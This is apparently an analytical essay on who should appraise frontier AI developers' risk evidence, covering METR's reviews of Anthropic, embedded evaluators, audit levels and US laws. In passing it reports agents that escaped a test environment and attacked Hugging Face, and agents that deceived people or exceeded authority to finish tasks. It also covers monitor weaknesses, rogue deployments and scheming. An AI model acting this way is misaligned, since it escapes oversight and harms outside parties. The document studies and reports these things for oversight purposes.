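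METR published another such pair in May. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the claim that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

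METR found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who put it at 1%. Five employees at first gave a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four chose the lowest answer and one never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But following up only on alarming answers corrects mistakes in just one direction, because an employee who had misread the question and underrated the model would not have been contacted.

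| Point at issue | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| One employee never answered the key question directly, but Anthropic counted a "no" | Significant issue | Removed, because METR expected Anthropic to disclose this |
| The risk report left out the word "modest" before the improvements to the model's tools | Minor issue | Removed, because METR expected Anthropic to add the word |
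| The survey's answer options and the reasoning from its results | Significant issues | The same |
| Overall judgement | The risk is very low, but the report's evidence does not establish this | The same |

METR wrote the updated review before Anthropic published its revisions. It recommends that readers use the original review, and says it will publish another if the revised report differs in any way that materially affects its opinions. The overall judgement stayed the same because the two expected changes would make the risk report describe the survey more accurately without making the survey stronger evidence.

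### Agreeing with a verdict without accepting its grounds

METR called the evidence in Anthropic's risk report inadequate but agreed with the verdict because it had other evidence. METR had run its own tests, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. With only the risk report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the verdict.

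The difference matters most at release, when nobody has months of public use to draw on. Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6 appears to have been right, but a relying party that acted on the survey alone would have been taking a risk, because the same survey about a more dangerous model could have produced the same reassuring answer.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its models low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version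 made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A method that would miss a high risk gives little support to a verdict of "low". Suppose that a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that the developer's methods return "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low, and 80% of the time when it is high. After a verdict of "low", the chance that the risk is high is

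(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.086,

or almost 9%, so the reader has learned very little. If the methods returned "low" for only 10% of high risks, the same verdict would bring the chance down to about 1%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer can share a developer's conclusion and still have good reason to reject its methods.

The grounds for a verdict also affect how long it lasts. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, the next model may not be safe. A verdict that rested on well-tested safeguards would be more likely to apply to the next model too.

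In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers one section of the August report. After seeing extensive non-public data, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15. An appraiser can thus agree with a developer about the level of danger and still doubt whether the developer has interpreted its own warning signs correctly.

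### Whose question the reviewer answers

The main objection to this arrangement is that the developer still chooses the question. In its May review, METR picked out five claims from Anthropic's risk report and rated each one. It found that Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research did not support the conclusion, because progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for instance if AI systems ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. This was a strong criticism because it concerned a harm that Anthropic's threat model already included. A reviewer who works through the developer's claims is less likely to spot a danger that the developer never considered. In the August report, Anthropic's case on misalignment includes the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, so Anthropic is also the first to judge whether it has asked about the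 right dangers.

The criteria have a similar effect. Under Anthropic's policy, one way for a model to cross the threshold for automated research is to help double the rate of AI progress. In the company's example, more computing power and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power by 9 in a normal year. At double the rate, the factor for a year would be 9 × 9 = 81. At 1.8 times the normal rate, it would be 9^1.8, or about 52, which falls short of this part of the threshold. A reviewer could correctly confirm that the model had not crossed the threshold while thinking that a factor of 52 was already alarming.

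Anthropic also has much control over when a review takes place. A full external review is compulsory only if the company concludes that a model has crossed that same threshold and either its leadership or the Trust judges that the redactions prevent readers from assessing the risk. The Trust can request a review at other times, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. METR's reviews of that report therefore took place more because Anthropic was willing than because it was obliged to have them.

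The terms of the earlier reviews gave Anthropic further control. It could have vetoed publication of both the May and the October reviews, though it let both appear and redacted nothing. METR was free to say publicly that the May review was under way, so a veto of that review would have been noticeable. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, which limited their ability to find evidence that Anthropic had left out. In November Anthropic could no longer veto publication and could redact only non-public information, but in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

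Developers can reply that somebody has to write the first version of the question, and that nobody else can yet write a better one. Anthropic calls its external reviews an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for them. Its reviewers may publish any concern about the report or the company's conduct, as long as they protect confidential information. Some people outside the companies agree that the methods are not yet established. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that it is premature to talk of "verifying" developers' claims, because there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. But Cotra proposes making the evidence public, because standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on somebody's private judgement.

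The reply is a good defence of letting the developer write first, but a weaker one of letting it set the criteria. If the methods are unsettled, the developer's choice of question is also partly a guess, and the developer has the most to gain from a reassuring answer. On Anthropic's own account, developers should appraise their own evidence only until someone else can do it properly. Its policy states that the best solution would probably be for third parties to determine which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

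## The view that independent evaluators should appraise the evidence

Anthropic's policy postpones outside appraisal until someone can do it properly. Some evaluators and researchers think outsiders could start now if developers gave them access. They argue that a verdict is more useful when the evaluator gains nothing from it, and that outsiders need deep access to reach a useful one.

### Why independence is not enough without access

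Self-appraisal also creates conflicts of interest outside AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point to the poor record of companies in other industries that were left "checking their own homework". Several of the paper's 48 authors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from demand for audits.

Cotra's answer to unsettled methods was to make the evidence public. Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication can be enough, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose audits in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

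Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a model through an external interface shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists what such tests can miss. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model could do damage inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not cover. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

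An incident in July 2026 illustrates the problem. During an internal hacking test, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of that model less than two weeks earlier. The incident depended on both the models and how OpenAI had set up its systems, and a pre-release test of a model is not suited to finding faults in those systems.

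The proposed remedy is the embedded assessment, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) defines as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while they work in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production. An evaluator inside the company can ask the engineer responsible about a surprising result the same day, and can investigate an incident sooner because the access is already in place.

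### From agreed terms to a published report

Charnock and colleagues want the developer and the evaluators to agree on access, confidentiality, independence and legal protection before the work begins, so that they don't have to negotiate these points after the evaluators have found something embarrassing. Evaluators would receive the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They could ask for more, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing.

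The access has three parts because each can correct the others. Documents describe how the company's monitoring should work, the systems show how it actually works, and staff may know why the two differ. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant employees. It also calls on developers to admit several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

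Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators examine at least how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

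Under this plan, evaluators would appraise the evidence, but the developer would remain the relying party and make the decisions. A senior employee would answer for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it meant to adopt. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. If that failed, they would go to government as the practice matures. They could not stop a release themselves.

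### Verifying or falsifying a developer's claims

Even an evaluator with full access needs to know what to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) supplies four such claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. Each claim requires different evidence, and Apollo holds that a developer must be able to make all four with confidence to continue safely.

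| Claim the developer should be able to make | What would count against it | What an evaluator would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks on which subversion earned a higher score | Training tasks, reward signals and intermediate versions of the model |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert | A realistic test in which it does | The model, the developer's tests and the freedom to write new ones |
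| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | One genuine attempt | Records of internal use and the monitoring system |
| The developer would detect subversive reasoning | Subversive reasoning that the monitors miss | The model's full written reasoning and the monitors |

The first claim departs most from ordinary testing. In a separate proposal, Apollo Research recommends "training-run assessments", in which a third party examines how a model changed during the later stages of training and how the developer responded to warning signs. A finished model that behaves well in tests might have learned to avoid subversion or only to avoid getting caught, and the training history could help evaluators tell which.

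Some of these claims are much easier to falsify than to verify. A single transcript could refute the claim that a model never attempted subversion, but no sample can establish it, because a sample, like a set of test runs, can miss rare behaviour. If ten of a developer's 100 million transcripts contained an attempt, an evaluator who read a random million would miss all ten about nine times out of ten. A targeted search would do better, but the evaluator would have to show that it could detect an attempt. This is why Apollo's third and fourth claims depend on each other. A clean record of internal use is weak evidence unless the monitors would have detected a problem. Cotra's warning against talk of "verifying" also applies here. An evaluator who has looked hard and failed to refute a claim has learned something, but should report how hard the search was.

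### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The level applies to the audit and not to the model, so an auditor could reach a favourable or a damning conclusion about the model at any level.

At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 matches best practice as of January 2026. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

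Labels like these would have made METR's reviews of Anthropic easier to compare. Two reviewers can agree that a risk is low even though one has read only the company's report and the other has searched its records. At present, readers learn what each reviewer examined from a description of the methods, which people tend to leave out when they quote the verdict.

Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when an important assumption fails. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance, respond to events such as a release or serious incident, and use automated checks for software that changes daily. The experts in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe would not rely on a fixed calendar alone either.

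### Three assessments in 2026

METR has led three exercises that put parts of this programme into practice. Charnock and colleagues identify METR's March test of Anthropic's internal monitoring as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers. METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, and published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August.

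| | Monitoring test at Anthropic | Frontier Risk Report | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | One METR employee for three weeks | A four-week assessment window covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher, on site for six days |
| Access | Internal systems, including some of the software that monitors AI agents | Each developer's most capable internal models, their unedited reasoning and non-public information about internal use | About 1,300 agent transcripts with unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
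| Main limits | A short pilot on a narrow range of activity | Companies could withdraw silently and redact their own non-public information | No ability to query the model involved; some activity missing from the data |

At Anthropic, the METR employee acted as a misbehaving AI agent and found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), defeating the existing monitors took only modest effort. But monitors that could read the employee's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitoring. This conclusion also depends on the premise that a model has to do its difficult planning in writing that monitors can read, which METR had evidence for from other tests. If a future model could plan without writing anything down, the conclusion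 would no longer hold, even if the monitoring had not changed.

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It gave the models software and hacking tasks, collected incidents of misbehaviour and asked the companies how they monitored their agents. Agents often deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

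METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it robust against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months. The exercise assessed companies instead of a single model at release, so METR can repeat it periodically, and METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

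The four companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But they could withdraw without public notice until they had approved the use of their information, so readers cannot tell from the list of participants whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It stands by its findings but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

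The investigation at OpenAI shows how important repeat visits can be. OpenAI first invited the team for two days at the end of July. The team raised questions in its first report about how OpenAI had put the data together, so OpenAI invited it back in early August. The team noted gaps in the data in a second report, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts on a third visit. With only one visit, the team would have had to publish with those gaps or trust that they did not matter.

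OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could cover, and left its own investigation and planned remedies out of scope. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also had less access than METR had envisaged. On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR published an outline of the questions that outside investigators should answer after such incidents and the access they might need. The Decoder reported that this access included searching training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, running experiments that remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. Transcripts alone let investigators describe in detail what the agents did, but provide much less evidence about why training produced agents that would do it.

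Developers' support for the approach grew quickly after this. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. Two months later, OpenAI agreed to a four-month pilot with a team of six. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the pilot as a step towards embedded evaluation.

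### Who should write the criteria

Advocates of independent appraisal disagree about whose standards the evaluators should apply. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own metrics and criteria, so that they do more than confirm that a company ran the tests it chose. METR had this freedom in the Frontier Risk Report, where it chose which danger to assess and how to break it down. But two evaluators could then judge the same evidence by different standards, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

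Apollo's proposal starts with the developer's claims. METR took a similar approach in March when it reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can hardly call it unfair to be judged on its own claims, and having to state a claim precisely may show that it is weak. But a developer could also make a claim so modest that no evidence would refute it. Apollo reduces this risk by specifying what the developer has to be able to claim, which means the evaluator has already written part of the criteria. The hardest question still open is who decides which tests are strong enough, because Apollo's second claim refers to "strong" evaluations and the verdict could depend on whether the developer or the evaluator makes that decision.

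The AI Evaluator Forum wants the profession to have standardised, codified and enforced conditions for credible evaluations. It gives AEF-1, its standard of minimum operating conditions, as an example. Such rules can establish that an evaluator had enough access and enough freedom to publish, but they do not determine how much dangerous ability is too much, or how many tests must find no problem before people should be reassured.

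Brundage and colleagues also want the profession to accredit auditors. They want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The system would be largely private, but government would have the final say over the non-profit's standards.

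These proposals can be combined. The profession could govern how evaluators behave, the developer could state its claims, and the evaluator could choose the tests. Each would then handle what it knows best, and a test that had become too easy for models could be replaced without rewriting the professional standard. The evaluator and the developer would still have to argue over how much evidence a claim needs.

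### Expertise, cost and trade secrets

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessors bring independence and specialist knowledge, but maintains that they can complement but not replace internal work and that their field is still young. Most of this is compatible with the advocates' case, because the company's internal work would continue as before, and embedded evaluators would appraise it and rely on the company's staff for explanations.

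The shortage of people is a more serious difficulty. If each of the three areas that Charnock and colleagues want covered needed a team of six, as Apollo's pilot does, continuous assessment of four developers would take

3 × 4 × 6 = 72 evaluators.

That figure is rough, but each of the 72 would need to understand unreleased systems well enough to question the people who built them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations subcontract or form consortia to fill gaps in their knowledge, and that accreditation have tiers and endorsements for specialities. They acknowledge that expanding too fast could lower quality. An evaluator that works with several developers can also pass general lessons about methods from one to another, which a developer's own staff can seldom do.

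Assessment also takes up the developer's time. Charnock and colleagues concede that it may slow or displace other work, and suggest contract templates and a dedicated company liaison to reduce the burden. Computing costs can also be large. METR took no payment for the OpenAI investigation, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. Few non-profits could easily pay that for six days on site, so an evaluator may need help from the developer it is examining.

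On trade secrets, Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators working on site will come across more sensitive information, sometimes by accident. They recommend vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off the premises and making them wait before joining a competitor. They also argue that sensitive systems are safer when evaluators use them on site than when the company opens them to remote access. Brundage and colleagues would let only part of the audit team see especially sensitive material, or have an AI system summarise it for auditors who could not see it directly. Those auditors would have to trust the summary.

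The OpenAI investigation suggests that a report can be informative even when some of the evidence is kept secret. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased other passages and marked them as paraphrases. Readers still learned how the agents had reasoned, though they lost some of the original wording.

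Developers also worry that evaluators will uncover improprieties that damage their reputation or create legal risk, although for the public, the chance of uncovering them is one reason to use evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think clear procedures for publication, redaction and legally compelled disclosure can partly manage the developers' concern.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators may need to keep test questions secret, even from developers. Working on site protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's, since the evaluator may have to run those tests on the developer's machines.

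## The view that public bodies should set the criteria

An evaluator might establish that a model has a one in 100,000 chance each year of helping someone kill thousands of people. Whether that chance is worth taking is a different kind of question, and knowing more about AI does not entitle anyone to answer it for everybody else. Most of the people at risk own no part of the developer, did not choose the evaluator and cannot vote either of them out. Supporters of public criteria conclude that lawmakers, or officials who answer to them, should decide how much risk a developer may impose. In the terms of RFC 9334, a public body would own the appraisal criteria, the decision rule or both, and someone else could still do the appraisal.

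In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that lawmakers should specify which AI systems need independent verification, based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be and whether the people affected can contest the system's decisions. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would apply those criteria but would not decide which risks call for regulation.

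Polls cited by Kalkar and colleagues partially support this view. In one, 86% of Americans favoured mandatory "independent safety standards" for AI developers, even if the standards slowed AI down. In another, by the IVO advocacy group Fathom, 56% would entrust independent experts with developing safeguards. The two results are compatible if a legislature decides how much risk is acceptable and specialists work out how to measure it.

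Governments have tried or proposed three arrangements. A law can require an audit but leave the criteria to the developer or the auditor. A state can set criteria and license private organisations to apply them. It can also appraise models itself, through a public institute.

### Audits against the developer's own framework

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed an AI safety law on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later.

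The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. But the act leaves each developer to set its own thresholds for how capable a model must be to pose such a risk, in a framework that the developer must publish and follow.

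The developer also picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's requirements, one of which is that the developer follow its own framework.

Such an audit could catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run. But a developer could still pass if it set a threshold too high for any model to reach and then followed its framework. It could also raise a threshold between audits if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

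State officials may see less than the auditor does. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the copy they receive can still be redacted. The Illinois General Assembly did anticipate that officials might obtain the full report, because it exempted unredacted copies in their possession from freedom-of-information requests.

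Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Charnock and colleagues note, signatories must also ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The developer recruits the evaluators and reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer also defines, and must justify, the risk tiers it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It may therefore compare independent evidence with a threshold it set itself.

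### Licences for private appraisers

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulates appraisers but does not require developers to use them. The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), covering their competence and independence. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the companies that IVOs assess may pay them at market rates. Each IVO sends the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods and funding, but the report need not include its verdicts on particular models.

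Earlier drafts gave the state a larger role. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified models. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side in a lawsuit showed otherwise. In a later version, a state commission would have developed the standards for assessing models, and in July the California State Assembly was still analysing a version with a commission. Lawmakers dropped both ideas. Under the final law, a court may take an audit into account but need not treat it as conclusive, and nobody in government has to decide how dangerous a model may be.

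Newsom signed a companion bill on the same day. From 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) allows only auditors on a state register to audit AI systems for compliance with California law. These auditors may not audit their own work, and they report to the company under audit, including on anything they could not assess. They must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. If developers dominate the bodies that write those standards, the developers will have written part of the criteria too.

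Connecticut comes closer to setting criteria itself, though on a small scale. HB 5222 became Public Act 26-100 in May (FastDemocracy, 2026). It allows the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five organisations for a pilot programme, according to an official analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Fathom describes the scheme as voluntary, with independent verification organisations judging whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state. The General Assembly said the purpose of an earlier, substantially similar pilot was compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, which suggests different concerns from pandemics and loss of control over AI. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies that pass can use the result to support their case in civil suits.

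A bill in Ohio, HB 628, would leave even the choice of risks to the licensed IVO. According to the argument from public mandate, this reverses the proper roles, because a private body would decide which dangers deserve attention and the state would only certify that body's independence.

The most ambitious proposal is federal. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and Kalkar and colleagues still counted it among proposed laws in October. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two different reviews:

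- A yearly compliance audit would apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. As in Illinois, the auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, although a federal official would set minimum requirements for frameworks.
- An ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO would apply to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, so a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still fail.

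The bill also defines what counts as adequate. A model's anticipated benefits have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each of them is. A simple way to write this is

chance of benefits × size of benefits > chance of catastrophe × size of catastrophe.

If an IVO expected a model to bring benefits worth $20 billion and estimated a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would pass. At a 3% chance, the expected loss would be $30 billion and it would fail. Someone still has to put a value on lives and decide whether profits for some people can offset danger to others. Congress would set the test but leave those choices largely to the IVO, which proposes the methods, and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who approves them. The organization appraising the evidence and an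 appointed official would therefore decide much of what counts as acceptable risk.

| Law or bill | Who picks the appraiser | Who writes the criteria | Who pays | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (audits from 2028) | The developer | The developer, on topics listed in the act | The developer | The developer; state officials and the public get a redacted copy |
| California SB 813 (designation criteria due by 2028) | Anyone who wants an assessment, from IVOs that the state designates | The IVO; the state sets criteria only for IVOs | The company under assessment may pay | No rule for verdicts; the state gets a yearly report on methods |
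| California AB 1405 (register due by 2029) | Whoever commissions the audit, from the state register | State law and industry standards | The company under audit may pay | The company under audit |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | The developer | The developer, above a federal minimum | The developer | The developer; officials and the public get a redacted copy |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (proposed) | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Congress sets the test; the IVO proposes methods for official approval | The developer, as the IVO's client | The Under Secretary and the developer, at the same time |

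None of these laws and bills has the state assign an appraiser to a developer. Public criteria would limit how much a developer could gain by choosing a lenient appraiser, but only if the criteria are specific enough for two appraisers to reach the same verdict.

The federal bill could also displace some of the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, and names the Illinois act as a target. If Congress passed the bill in time, the Illinois audits might never begin. California's SB 813 might survive because it places no duty on developers. In the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, its sponsor presented SB 813 as a response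 to a federal government "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks.

### The state as appraiser

A government can also employ the appraisers. The UK's AISI is the main example, and its work on recent models shows that a public body can run demanding technical tests. It does not depend on developers' fees, and government specialists can use secret knowledge about weapons that no private evaluator could obtain.

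However, a public appraiser does not necessarily apply criteria set by a public body. AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards with requests that OpenAI had supplied, and developers compare AISI's findings with their own thresholds. According to the argument from public mandate, this arrangement is only half right, because developers still set the criteria.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it. A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would write CAISI into law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary would appoint its director, who would oversee evaluations of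 AI systems from the United States and its competitors.

This arrangement creates a conflict of interest even if everyone at CAISI is honest. The Department of Commerce exists partly to promote American business, and American models could lose sales abroad if CAISI judged them harshly, or gain sales if it judged Chinese models harshly. AISI is in a similar position because it belongs to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for growing the country's AI industry.

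Governments also buy AI, and a department that depends on a model has a reason to avoid unfavourable findings about it. That interest may affect what the criteria cover. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A state legislature may have legal reasons not to regulate federal agencies, but those reasons do not apply to Congress. An appraiser that followed the FRONTIER Act's definition could leave out the danger from a model's lawful use in a federal weapons programme.

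As some protection against these pressures, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that designates IVOs should not carry out evaluations itself. They add that it may need insulation from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps, and that it could even be private. They cite ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees using published criteria, expert review and formal appeals. The June draft would instead have had CAISI both license IVOs and evaluate models. The FRONTIER Act moves licensing to the Under Secretary, who would still work for the commerce secretary.

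### Whose needs the criteria serve

Criteria written by a legislature can still reflect developers' priorities. Kalkar and colleagues argue that American laws and bills on IVOs concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophic risk, and so confuse the company under evaluation with the people whose decisions the evaluation should inform. Developers' priorities then shape which questions evaluators ask, what access they get and what counts as credible evidence, even if the evaluators are formally independent.

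Many other people need to make decisions about AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said that their organisations used AI in at least one business function. The same model might draft emails for one employer and screen job applicants for another, and perhaps only the screening would need independent verification. A test of whether the model can help to make a pathogen does not show the second employer or the applicants whether the model screens fairly.

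Kalkar and colleagues would therefore attach each verdict to a particular use, specifying the model version, purpose, group of users and form of human oversight. The verdict would not carry over to a different workplace or population. The criteria would cover reliability, accessibility, effects on work and who receives the benefits and burdens. Appraisers would need to know the setting as well as the technology. To judge accessibility, for instance, they might need disabled people to test a system at home or at work.

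They would also need information from the developer, which the organisation using the system often lacks. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside company for data about its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency could not supply complete, credible and timely information. The audit suffered, despite the auditor's public mandate, because the evidence was held outside the agency.

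The four people who wrote this paper work for organisations that evaluate AI or advocate its evaluation, and a broader remit would mean more work for such organisations. There is also a good case for giving catastrophic risks special treatment. The victims of an engineered pandemic may have had nothing to do with the model, and no court could compensate them properly. Other laws already deal with unfair hiring, and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how organisations use AI. Even so, a country that trained its evaluators to look only for catastrophes would have few people able to check the hiring system. Broader criteria need not displace catastrophic risk, which would still rank near the top by Kalkar and colleagues' tests of severity and reversibility.

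Their clearest example of a developer shaping public criteria is a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, which proposed the decision rule the government would use in regulating Anthropic itself. They report that the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The event would have to be able to kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage.

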